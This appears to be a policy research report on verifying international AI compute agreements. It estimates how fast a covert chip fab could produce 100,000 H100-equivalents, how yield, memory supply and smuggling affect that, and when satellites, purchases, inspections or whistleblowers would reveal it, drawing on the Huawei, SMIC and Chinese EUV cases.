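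Measuring compute as a share of the world total adjusts for this growth. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so 1% was about 200,000. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Three more years at that pace would raise the 1% mark to about 7 million. A share is a good measure if the worry is that the cheat will overtake everyone else, but a poor one for a particular dangerous capability, because the compute needed for that doesn't rise when other people buy more chips.

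Another option is the amount needed for a frontier training run:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes a training run of 100 days in which the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so one chip would perform 3.4 × 10^21 operations in that time and 100,000 chips would perform 3.4 × 10^26. That is close to the paper's figure of 4 × 10^26 for Grok 3, which Berg and Ho considered the largest training run up to mid-2025. The same 100,000 chips could repeat GPT-4's training in about six days.

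However, the compute used in frontier runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. If that rate held after Grok 3, a frontier run in mid-2027 would need about 2 million H100-equivalents for 100 days. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If they halved it every year, then five years from now 100,000 chips could do what 3.2 million do today. The significant amount therefore rises over time if the concern is a rival keeping up with the frontier, and falls if the concern is a fixed capability.

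The amount of AI work an H100-equivalent can do also changes over time. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw compute grew only 2.6-fold. An average H100-equivalent could therefore run nearly 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of the year as at the start. A covert fab making an old design would miss any part of that gain that came from newer hardware.

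### The limits in draft agreements

Draft agreements already propose limits on AI compute, but the limits vary enormously. Koopmanschap and Barten list limits from four proposals published in 2025: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and plans by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. Some limits apply to the total operations in a training run and others to the speed of a group of chips. The table converts both into H100-equivalents, using 16-bit operations. For limits on total operations, the conversion assumes the 100-day run at 40% utilisation.

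| Limit | Proposal | H100-equivalents needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster allowed without monitoring | Scher and colleagues | 16 |
| 10^17 operations per second, licence required above this | Miotti and colleagues | 100 |
| 10^24 operations in total, banned above this | Scher and colleagues | 290 |
| 10^18 operations per second, licence required above this | Aguirre | 1,000 |
| 10^25 operations in total, banned above this | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2,900 |
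| 10^19 operations per second, banned above this | Miotti and colleagues | 10,000 |
| 10^20 operations per second, banned above this | Aguirre | 100,000 |
| 10^27 operations in total, banned above this | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 290,000 |

The lowest limits are precautionary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training above 10^24 operations, below the 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, to leave a margin for better algorithms. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it. A covert fab could pass these low limits within days of its first good output, so they are of little use for judging whether a verifier detected the fab early or late.

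A reasonable working figure is 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is about enough to repeat the largest known training run of mid-2025, and it equals Aguirre's limit on computing speed. A state might also manage to use that much in secret, since Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The case for this figure is weaker for later years, so the dates below also cover 10,000 and 1 million.

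### Why large chips suffer most from defects

How fast a fab reaches any of these amounts depends mostly on yield. The simplest model assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random. The number on each die (a single piece of silicon) then follows a Poisson distribution whose average is the die's area A, in square centimetres, times the defect density D. A die works only if it has no fatal defects, and the chance of that is

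yield = e^(−A × D)

Doubling a die's area squares its yield, so a process that yields 50% for one die size yields 25% for a die twice as large and about 6% for one four times as large. Epoch AI gives the example of a 1.37 cm² Huawei phone chip. If 70% of these chips work, the process has 0.26 defects per cm² and would yield only 12% for an 8 cm² die.

AI chips need large dies because a larger die holds more arithmetic units. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 6.65 cm² each. Its main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 4 cm² each.

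| Defects per cm² | Phone chip, 1.37 cm² | Ascend 950 die, 4 cm² | Ascend 910C die, 6.65 cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 14% | 4% |
| 0.26 | 70% | 35% | 18% |
| 0.14 | 83% | 57% | 39% |

When defect density falls from 0.5 to 0.14, the phone chip's yield rises by about two thirds, while the 910C die's yield rises elevenfold. A fab that makes phone chips reasonably well may therefore be almost unable to make large AI chips.

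The formula somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies. Real defects tend to cluster, so some dies have several defects while others nearby have none. Designers can also include spare circuits or switch off a faulty part of a chip and use the rest.

Defect density falls during a production ramp as engineers find and remove the causes of defects. The worst causes are usually the easiest to find, so progress tends to be fastest at the start. Engineers at a small fab learn more slowly than those at a large one because they have fewer wafers to study. The rate of improvement at Chinese fabs is not public, so any forecast for a covert fab has to use an assumed rate.

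### What outsiders know about Chinese yields

Firm figures for the yield of Chinese AI chips are scarce. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025) that SMIC's yields on its 7-nanometre-class processes were poor because of an immature process, export controls and the size of the Ascend dies, but they gave no percentage.

Their forecast allows a rough estimate of the yield. They estimated that SMIC would have capacity for at least 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that a single-digit percentage of its capacity could produce more than a million Ascend dies. If they meant a million a year, even 9% of the capacity, or 5,400 wafers a month, would need a yield of about 19%. The 18% in the table is very close, but neither figure was measured, and the 18% comes from Epoch AI's assumption about phone chips.

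Huawei's designs also suggest that large dies are a problem. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank its dies for the Ascend 950 to improve yield, because the new chip relies much more on SMIC. Many of the dies in the 910C came from TSMC, which made nearly 3 million for Huawei in violation of export controls. McGuire says SMIC may have made few or none of the dies for Huawei's 910-series chips, but Patel and colleagues expected it to make enough for a million 910Cs in 2025 alone. If McGuire is right, a yield of 18% would be too generous for a new fab.

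### A fab with 5,000 wafers a month

Suppose a covert fab starts 5,000 wafers a month, about a twelfth of the capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2026, and makes dies the size of the 910C's. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm², enough for 106 such dies if none were lost at the edge. The standard correction for incomplete dies at the edge reduces that to about 80.

The example values each working die at 0.32 of an H100. Epoch AI's totals for Huawei's 2026 production imply that a complete 910C has 0.79 of an H100's speed on paper, or 0.39 per die. In practice, according to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, or 0.30 per die. The assumed value lies between the two and is closer to the measured one. The fab's monthly output is then

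5,000 wafers × 80 dies × yield × 0.32 = 128,000 × yield

in H100-equivalents.

| Defects per cm² | Yield | Working dies per month | H100-equivalents per month | Time to make 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 14,000 | 4,600 | 22 months |
| 0.26 | 18% | 71,000 | 23,000 | 4.4 months |
| 0.14 | 39% | 158,000 | 50,000 | 2 months |

A fab with the same building, tools and number of wafers can take anywhere from two months to almost two years to reach that amount of compute. Some chips also fail during packaging, when workers join the dies to their memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of 910Cs survive this step, which would lengthen the range to 2.5 to 27 months.

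An owner with a poor process would get more compute from smaller dies. About 143 dies of the Ascend 950's size fit on a wafer, and each is worth about a quarter of an H100. At 0.5 defects per cm², 14% of the dies would work, so the fab would make 24,000 H100-equivalents a month and reach 100,000 in about four months. Part of this advantage comes from the newer SMIC process used for the 950, which a covert fab might not have. Still, the 22-month figure applies only to an owner who uses large dies and never improves the process.

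In a real ramp, the number of wafers and the yield would rise together. The next table uses the three schedules for a separate covert fab, which have ramps of 12, 18 and 24 months. It assumes that wafer starts climb steadily from zero to 5,000 a month while defect density falls by a constant percentage each month, from 0.5 to 0.14. It also assumes the larger dies and plentiful memory.

| Months from the start of site work | Fast | Middle | Slow |
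|---|---|---|---|
| Volume production starts | 20 | 48 | 84 |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 25 | 54 | 91 |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 30 | 61 | 100 |
| 1 million H100-equivalents | 48 | 80 | 120 |

Making the significant amount a hundred times larger delays the date a fab would reach it by only two to two and a half years, because the fab produces so much once it has finished its ramp. The gap between the fast and slow schedules is almost six years when the significant amount is 100,000. An analyst with limited time should therefore focus more on how quickly a state could build and start the fab than on the exact amount of compute that matters.

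The dates are based on when dies leave the fab, before packaging. Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished Ascend chip. Delays like this matter a great deal when production is growing quickly. In Epoch AI's model of Huawei, adding the five months and treating each year's forecast of memory capacity as the level reached in December together cut the estimate of 2026 production from Chinese memory to a quarter of what it had been.

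### The limit set by memory

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many standard AI chips the fab can make, however many good dies it produces. Patel and colleagues calculate that 13 million HBM stacks would supply 1.6 million 910Cs, or about eight each. At the example's value per chip, 100,000 H100-equivalents means about 156,000 finished chips, which need 1.25 million stacks.

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, would struggle to supply that many in secret. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. At the same value per die, those chips amount to 160,000 to 190,000 H100-equivalents. Even if the covert project took every stack, it could finish at most 16,000 H100-equivalents a month. With a 39% yield, about 70% of the fab's good dies would have no memory, and reaching 100,000 H100-equivalents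 would take at least six months instead of two. With a tenth of CXMT's stacks, it would take more than five years. At a 4% yield, the fab would need only about a third of CXMT's production, and bad dies would limit output more than memory would.

This limit is loosening quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM can support about 240,000 Huawei chips in 2026, or 120,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly a million H100-equivalents in 2028. By then, a covert project could reach 100,000 H100-equivalents in about a year by taking a tenth of the supply.

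Stockpiling HBM could remove the limit for a while. The United States announced HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between those dates. At that rate, a buyer could collect the 1.25 million stacks needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents in less than a week. Negotiations for an AI agreement would probably give a government far longer than that to prepare.

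The owner could also use slower memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 of a version of the Ascend 950 that probably has no HBM. This version suits processing prompts, when the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches. Patel and colleagues consider slower memory unsuitable for leading language models trained with modern methods. A fab without HBM could therefore still produce useful chips, but 100,000 H100-equivalents of them would be less useful than the same amount with HBM.

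### Open production and smuggling

Estimates of Huawei's openly sold output differ widely, which is a reason for caution about any estimate for a hidden fab. For 2025, they range from 200,000 AI chips (US Department of Commerce, as reported by McGuire) to 805,000 (Patel and colleagues). Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Huawei relies on stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory for most of these chips. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company, aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but it needs scarce SMIC wafers and HBM.

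The example fab would be a substantial producer by Chinese standards but tiny by world standards. With a 39% yield and enough memory, it would make about 150,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* reports that Huawei shipped 132,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million in 2026, or 100,000 about every 38 hours.

Because so many chips are made openly, smuggling is a serious alternative to a secret fab. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. That median estimate is about a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's.

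A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the number of chips at each step and combined the results. For the first step, it added up chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. After adjusting for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling, it got a median of 530,000. For the second step, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales and allowed for buyers who avoid dealers, which gave 700,000. Each method has a wide margin of error, but their rough agreement is some reason to trust the order of magnitude.

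The largest unknown in the first method is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's median estimate is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Smuggling is easier to reconstruct than to stop, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. By then the chips are already in use, so such detection gives no warning.

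Smuggling has supplied AI compute about as fast as a good covert fab would. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025, or 40,000 a month. The example fab would need a yield of about 31% to match that rate, and its owner would wait years for the first chip.

### When a secret fab would add much

For a state that already has many AI chips, the easiest way to cheat at the start of an agreement is to leave some of them out of its declaration. China has received about 10% of the compute delivered worldwide since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so hiding a tenth of them would provide 200,000 immediately. Outsiders might not notice the missing chips, since the 90% interval for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million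 wide. A fab that delivered another 100,000 five years later would hardly change the state's position.

A covert fab matters much more if the agreement accounts for existing chips. If inspectors found nearly all of them through sales records, whistleblowers and searches of data centres, and then tracked new production at the few large open fabs, a state that wanted an undeclared supply would have to make its own chips. Covert fabs therefore make up a larger share of the remaining risk as the rest of the verification improves.

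A secret fab also gains an advantage over a hidden stock of chips as time passes. Once an agreement cuts off new supplies, the stock can only shrink, because chips fail and the owner cannot openly replace them, while the fab keeps making more. A fab is also an option for a government that complied at first and changed its mind after it was too late to hide chips from the original count.

With a yield of 39% and enough memory, the example fab would need 13 months to produce as much compute as all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. It would need almost two and a half years at an 18% yield and about twelve years at 4%. On the middle schedule, which includes a gradual ramp-up in production, the fab would reach that amount about six years after site work began. An agreement meant to last only three or four years would have ended by then, so its verifiers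 would do better to concentrate on existing chips.

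## When outsiders would notice a covert fab

A covert fab would leave evidence for years before it had made a significant amount of compute. On the middle schedule, in which a state constructs a new building and copies a process it already has, about five years pass between the start of site work and the 100,000th H100-equivalent. Early evidence, such as hiring, leaves the most time to act but has many innocent explanations. A finished chip can prove what the fab is able to make, but only after production has begun.

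The table gives the month, counted from the start of site work, when each kind of evidence first exists, and how many months then remain before the fab has made 100,000 H100-equivalents. On the fast schedule, the owner starts with an empty building and a stock of tools. The utility dates are estimates based on how long each construction stage usually takes.

| Evidence | Middle schedule: first exists | Months left | Fast schedule: first exists | Months left |
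|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and tool orders | Before month 0 | More than 61 | Before month 0, perhaps by years | More than 30 |
| Construction imagery | Month 0 | 61 | Months 0–6, mostly alterations | 24–30 |
| Power and utility connections | Months 12–24 | 37–49 | Months 0–6 | 24–30 |
| Chemical and gas deliveries | About month 24 | 37 | About month 6 | 24 |
| First finished wafers | Month 33 | 28 | Month 12 | 18 |
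| First 10,000 H100-equivalents | Month 54 | 7 | Month 25 | 5 |

These are the earliest dates on which a verifier could notice something, but the actual date could be much later. For example, the hall at Kangson was visible to satellites by 2002, but American agencies did not notice it until 2007.

### Evidence at each stage of the build

An owner has to choose the manufacturing process before designing the building, so the search for engineers and tools starts before construction begins. Few people have the right experience. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. They think a state would find it very difficult to build advanced chip production without such experts.

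Purchases are harder to interpret. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), a survey of ways to check compliance, warns that many AI-related purchases may have legitimate uses, so forbidden ones are hard to pick out. Because every fab needs etching machines, an order for them is weaker evidence of a secret project than an order for thousands of centrifuge parts, which has few innocent explanations.

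Foreign orders are also becoming a weaker signal in China's case. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that China had begun producing its own immersion deep-ultraviolet lithography machines. Production is still small, at five machines a year against 130 for ASML, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). But a fab that starts 5,000 wafers a month is small too, so even a few domestic machines could reduce its need for foreign orders. Some evidence abroad would probably remain, because the domestic machines still contain foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leading Chinese machine uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML.

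Satellites can photograph a new site as soon as digging begins. Scher and Thiergart rate this way of finding fabs as highly feasible and ready within a year, although they warn that analysts may struggle to tell data centres from other industrial buildings. VerWey counted 635 fabs on new sites over three decades, or about 20 a year worldwide, which is few enough for analysts to examine each one. It is harder to recognise an unannounced fab and work out what it makes. On the fast schedule, satellites may have little to photograph, as when North Korea converted its workshop at Yongbyon.

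A fab needs electricity, water and gas before its tools arrive, because the air has to be clean and the temperature stable first. Published work on AI verification barely covers how visible these utility connections would be. Scher and Thiergart, for instance, discuss analysing the power grid to find data centres. A fab's scale still makes it easier to detect than the centrifuge plant Kemp describes, which could run on a single diesel generator. Ordinary fabs need the same supplies, so the connections suggest only that the building is a fab.

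Deliveries of chemicals and gases begin when engineers start testing the tools and grow with the number of wafers, so they are the first evidence of how much a fab is producing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking, and they think a system to track materials and components would take one to three years to prepare. Seeing no deliveries would not be reassuring, since nobody saw the hundreds of uranium cylinders that Yongbyon should have handled.

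A finished chip is much better evidence, because specialists can open it and measure how finely the fab printed its features. But they need to obtain one first, and the owner of a covert fab would have no reason to sell any. The verifier would more likely find the chips in a data centre. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and chips made on an older process would need more power for the same work. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for finding data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. On the middle schedule, a single site would reach that size around month 54, only seven months before the fab had made 100,000.

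Sales records would not help much at this last stage. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Another 100,000 from a secret fab would be hard to notice among these.

### The fab network linked to Huawei

Three Chinese projects offer a rough test of this sequence, because their owners wanted little attention and outsiders still learned of them. Huawei's chipmaking project is the closest to a covert fab. The United States restricted exports to the Chinese electronics company in 2019, and Huawei moved into making its own chips in 2022.

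On 22 August 2023 Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, that Huawei was building a collection of secret fabs across China. Business Recorder's *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023) reports that Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants, was building three more and was receiving an estimated $30 billion from the state.

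Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) estimated in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that the network bought almost no foreign chipmaking equipment in 2022 and would spend $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. They put the growth in 2024 at 27%, which implies spending of about $5.7 billion in 2023. More than half of the equipment came from American companies. The trade group could plausibly have learned of the network from suppliers who noticed its orders, but Business Recorder does not say how the group found out.

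The lead time depends on what counts as output. If any chip production counts, the public warning came 8 to 20 months late, because Huawei started producing chips sometime in 2022. It is unclear when the network's own new fabs made their first AI chips. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei still relied primarily on SMIC for its AI chips. If the new fabs were not an important source by then, the public had at least 14 months' notice of them.

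Satellite images that Patel and colleagues published show a company called Pengjin building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, which makes advanced processors and is on the American restricted list. Pengjin was not on the list and could import nearly all the equipment PXW could not. It was officially a start-up for gallium nitride chips, which have different uses from silicon ones. Patel and colleagues think the two companies would obviously share equipment. They may well be right, but the images show only that the buildings are neighbours, not what each was for.

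### SMIC's 7-nanometre chips

SMIC never hid its fabs, but outsiders did not know how advanced a process it was running in them. SMIC probably began developing its 7-nanometre-class process soon after Liang Mong-song arrived in October 2017, and a simple bitcoin-mining chip made with it was on sale by mid-2021. TechInsights took the chip apart and identified the process in July 2022, about a year after the first sales.

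Liang's resignation letter, which reached the press in December 2020, gave an earlier warning to anyone who believed it, about four months before trial production and roughly half a year before the first sales. But it was a claim by one executive in a dispute with his employer, so it justified suspicion at most.

Huawei's Mate 60 Pro went on sale at the end of August 2023, and TechInsights identified its processor as a SMIC 7-nanometre-class chip within about a week. But a wafer spends about three months in a fab, so SMIC must have started making the processors by May at the latest. Any method that depends on a product reaching the shops will lag the start of production by at least that long, however fast the laboratory works.

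The 2022 discovery that SMIC could make 7-nanometre-class chips at all still came before larger output. Patel and colleagues date the first shipments from N+2, the SMIC process that also makes Huawei's AI chips, to 2023, which is 6 to 17 months after the discovery.

### The lithography prototype

China's attempt to build an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine is the best example of deliberate secrecy in the chip industry, although it is not a fab project. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor. It was generating extreme-ultraviolet light but had made no working chips. Two people with knowledge of the project described it to Reuters, which was the first to report it. Semafor's *China advances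 on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) dates the disclosure to 17 December 2025.

The project grew out of a six-year state effort, and China's drive to recruit chip experts from abroad began in 2019. Some recruits worked under false names, and Huawei coordinated a network of companies and institutes with thousands of engineers. If the secrecy began with the recruitment drive, it lasted about six years. The project became public roughly nine to eleven months after the machine first worked.

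Nearly all the earlier signs involved personnel. Two ASML employees told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. In March 2025 a Chinese optics institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers, and in April Dutch intelligence warned that China was recruiting Western scientists and technology workers. That same month, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about a commercial machine. But the signs were consistent with both his view and a finished prototype, and it remained unclear whether a prototype existed until people who knew about the project spoke to Reuters.

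The machine had still produced no chips when James reviewed China's toolmaking plans in August 2026. In October, Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing such machines but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). That month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate prototype of the light source. Its output is only 15 watts, and Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production.

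If the prototype makes its first working chips between 2028 and 2030, the lead time will be two to five years. It could be far longer, because the experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade. One expert, Kim Hyung-joon, said that state-backed projects face pressure to show results and that publicity for prototypes can attract funding. A verifier who took such announcements at face value would expect output too early.

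| Project | Start | Outsiders learned | Lead time to first success | Lead time to larger output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei-linked fabs | 2022 | August 2023, trade group | −8 to −20 months (first chips of any kind) | At least +14 months (AI chips from its own new fabs) |
| SMIC 7-nanometre chips | October 2017 | July 2022, teardown; December 2020, letter | About −1 year; +6 months from the letter | +6 to +17 months (N+2 shipments) |
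| Lithography prototype | 2019 | December 2025, press report | −9 to −11 months (first light) | +2 to +5 years, or more (working chips) |

In all three cases, the public had firm knowledge of the project roughly a year after its first technical success, but before its output reached a scale that mattered. Three cases cannot establish a rule, particularly since we know of them only because the secret came out. Governments may also have known earlier than the public, as the United States did with Kangson.

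### How a treaty-breaker would differ

No inspection agreement covered any of these projects, so nobody had the right to demand a visit or interview the staff. That made them easier to hide than a fab would be under a treaty. But their owners also had less to fear from exposure. SMIC let a customer sell its chips to the public, and Huawei's network bought equipment on a scale that any supplier would notice. A government that had signed a treaty would have reason to be more careful, and it would want to use the chips itself rather than sell them.

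Chipmaking is also an ordinary industry, so in most countries a new fab is routine business news, while a hall full of undeclared centrifuges is alarming whatever the owner says about it. For example, an overhead track carries wafers between two of SMIC's fabs, which Patel and colleagues regard as effectively one plant. The United States has restricted sales to one because it makes advanced chips, but the other can import a wider range of tools because it officially makes older ones. Even perfect photographs of both buildings would not show which wafers move between them. Confirming a fab's purpose after finding the site is therefore likely to take longer than it did for most enrichment plants.

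### Why specialists doubt a fab could stay secret

Scher and Thiergart base their confidence on the industry's dependence on a few places and people. Fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips, and the fabs need components, such as extreme-ultraviolet machines, that few suppliers can provide. They think tracking those components would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years. A state that tried would need so many scarce specialists that international rules and whistleblower programmes might be enough to expose it.

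Scher and Thiergart's argument assumes a state willing to spend billions of dollars on AI and potentially billions more on evading verification. They say the argument would be weaker if another way to make chips appeared, perhaps with help from highly capable AI systems. China's lithography project is a partial test. It needed exactly the people Scher and Thiergart would track, and two people who knew about it eventually talked to reporters. By then, however, the project had built a working light source by hiring recently retired ASML staff, whom the company has difficulty tracking under European privacy law. An agreement could give verifiers better access to information about former employees than ASML has.

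Koopmanschap and Barten think a frontier fab is too large and complex to hide today. They expect that to change if the amount of compute that counts as dangerous falls, because simpler and smaller fabs would then be enough. Even then, they argue, the fab would be larger and easier to find than the data centres that could break the agreement at the same threshold. The search for hidden data centres would therefore fail before the search for hidden fabs.

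Koopmanschap and Barten's case about frontier fabs is much weaker for a fab that copies SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process, because the technology is older and China already has people who run it. Such a fab would not make frontier chips by the standards of 2026, but with a good yield and enough memory it could produce 100,000 H100-equivalents within a few months of finishing its production ramp. Koopmanschap and Barten's argument about size applies to a building that the owner wants to hide completely, and is weaker for a plant that everyone can see but takes for an ordinary fab, or for a secret line inside a declared one.

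The comparison with data centres is more persuasive. A covert fab's chips have to run somewhere, so a state has to hide both the fab and the data centres, which gives the verifier a second chance to detect the fab. However, a data centre can expose the fab only after the fab has delivered chips.

### What fab monitoring would add

Draft agreements differ on how closely to watch fabs. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six would track chip production, but only three include fab inspections and only two include export controls on fab equipment. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is among the strictest because it would halt production at any fab that inspectors could not track.

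Mandatory registration would do the most to bring detection forward. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the main parts of the supply chain should register their production facilities with a central verifier. Without such a rule, an unannounced fab is legal until it makes forbidden chips, which on the middle schedule cannot happen before month 33. If every fab had to register before construction, an unregistered one would be a violation from month 0. The verifier would then only have to show that the building is a fab, which it could do from the cleanroom and tools without seeing a chip. The Additional Protocol had a similar effect on nuclear verification by making an undeclared centrifuge workshop suspicious in itself.

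The register would have to be long. Fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge chips, but deep-ultraviolet machines are also standard equipment in fabs that make older chips, and VerWey's data contain hundreds of fabs. A register that covered only the cutting-edge facilities would leave out the plants most suitable for conversion.

Even false declarations help inspectors because, as Baker points out, detailed reporting forces a cheating state to tell more detailed lies, which inspectors can check against each other. The IAEA requires states to submit the floor plans of nuclear plants, and its inspectors compare them with the building during and after construction. The same practice at a fab would let inspectors ask about unexplained space before any tools arrived.

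Inspectors could audit the stock of machines and wafers at a declared fab. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) adds that they could take finished chips apart and monitor the use of chip design software, most of which comes from three companies. Scher proposes these measures to check limits on research, but monitoring design software would also provide early evidence of a covert fab. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or more, so a new design would exist well before the fab made its first wafer.

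Counting chips is harder than counting missiles. Baker explains that under their arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed 30 monitors around the other's missile plants, and the monitors checked whatever was large enough to contain a forbidden missile. Nobody can check everything large enough to contain a chip, so inspectors would have to compare the wafers that enter a fab with the working dies that leave it, which requires estimating the yield. The example fab processes 5,000 wafers a month, with 80 large dies on each. If the inspectors' estimate of its yield is two percentage points too low, they miss 8,000 working dies a month, or about 2,600 H100-equivalents. With that error, they would miss 100,000 H100-equivalents in a little over three years, or in just over three months at a fab twelve times the size.

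Inspections are also expensive, invasive and a threat to trade secrets, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, which warns that chipmaking is so complex that inspectors without specialised expertise might miss a violation. Most people with that expertise work for chipmakers, and chipmakers will not want a competitor's former engineer inspecting their fabs.

An agreement could allow short-notice inspections of suspicious undeclared sites. Scher takes the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model, because it lets any party request such an inspection at any facility in any member state, which cannot refuse. No party has ever requested one. If governments were equally reluctant to request inspections of suspected fabs, the time between suspicion and confirmation would stay long, whatever the treaty allowed.

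### Whistleblowers

Insiders can reveal a building's purpose, which satellites cannot, and they can do so from the day the project hires them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is optimistic about insiders, arguing that states would sign such a treaty only if concern about AI were widespread, and that some of the people who shared the concern would be in a position to report violations.

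*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) is more cautious. It counts whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three of six separate layers of verification. Whistleblower programmes are simple and ready to use, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are.

A fab differs most from a small centrifuge plant in the number of people involved. Kemp's plant would need only a few dozen, while building Exyte's example fab takes 15,000 to 20,000 person-years, at 2,000 hours a year. A smaller fab would take less work to build, and most of the builders would not know what it was for, but its permanent staff would still be far larger than that of Kemp's plant.

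If each person has the same small chance of talking each year, the chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − e^(−s × N × T)

where s is the number of disclosures per person per year, N is the number of people and T is the time in years. The lithography project gives a very rough value for s, on the assumption that one of its own staff exposed it. If it employed 3,000 people on average (Reuters says only "thousands") for six years before anyone spoke to the press, the rate is one disclosure per 18,000 person-years. A covert fab with 2,000 informed staff would then have a 36% chance of exposure within four years. A single case puts hardly any limit on the answer, though, and the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 81%.

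Verifiers can try to raise the rate of whistleblowing. Scher suggests anonymous channels, asylum that extends to a whistleblower's family, and payments like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If such measures made people five times as likely to talk, the 36% in the example would rise to 89%. Nobody knows whether they would work that well on staff whom a government had chosen for loyalty and kept under watch.

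Staff also have to know that they are breaking an agreement. A technician maintaining an etching machine does the same work whether the chips go into cars or a secret data centre, and Reuters reports that Huawei keeps its chip teams isolated from one another. A public register of fabs would help here too, because workers who could not tell what the chips were for could still check whether their fab was listed.

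## Setting the two clocks against each other

A verifier learns of a covert fab in time if governments can still stop it before it makes a significant amount of compute, which the calculations below take to be 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chance of learning in time depends on how long the fab needs to make that much, how likely outsiders are to find it in each year of hiding, and how long governments take to respond. On the fast, middle and slow schedules, a separate covert fab would reach that amount 30, 61 and 100 months after site work begins.

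### The chance of finding a fab in time

As with enrichment plants, if outsiders find a hidden fab at a steady rate of r per year, and the fab needs T years to make the significant amount, then

chance of detection before output = 1 − exp(−r × T)

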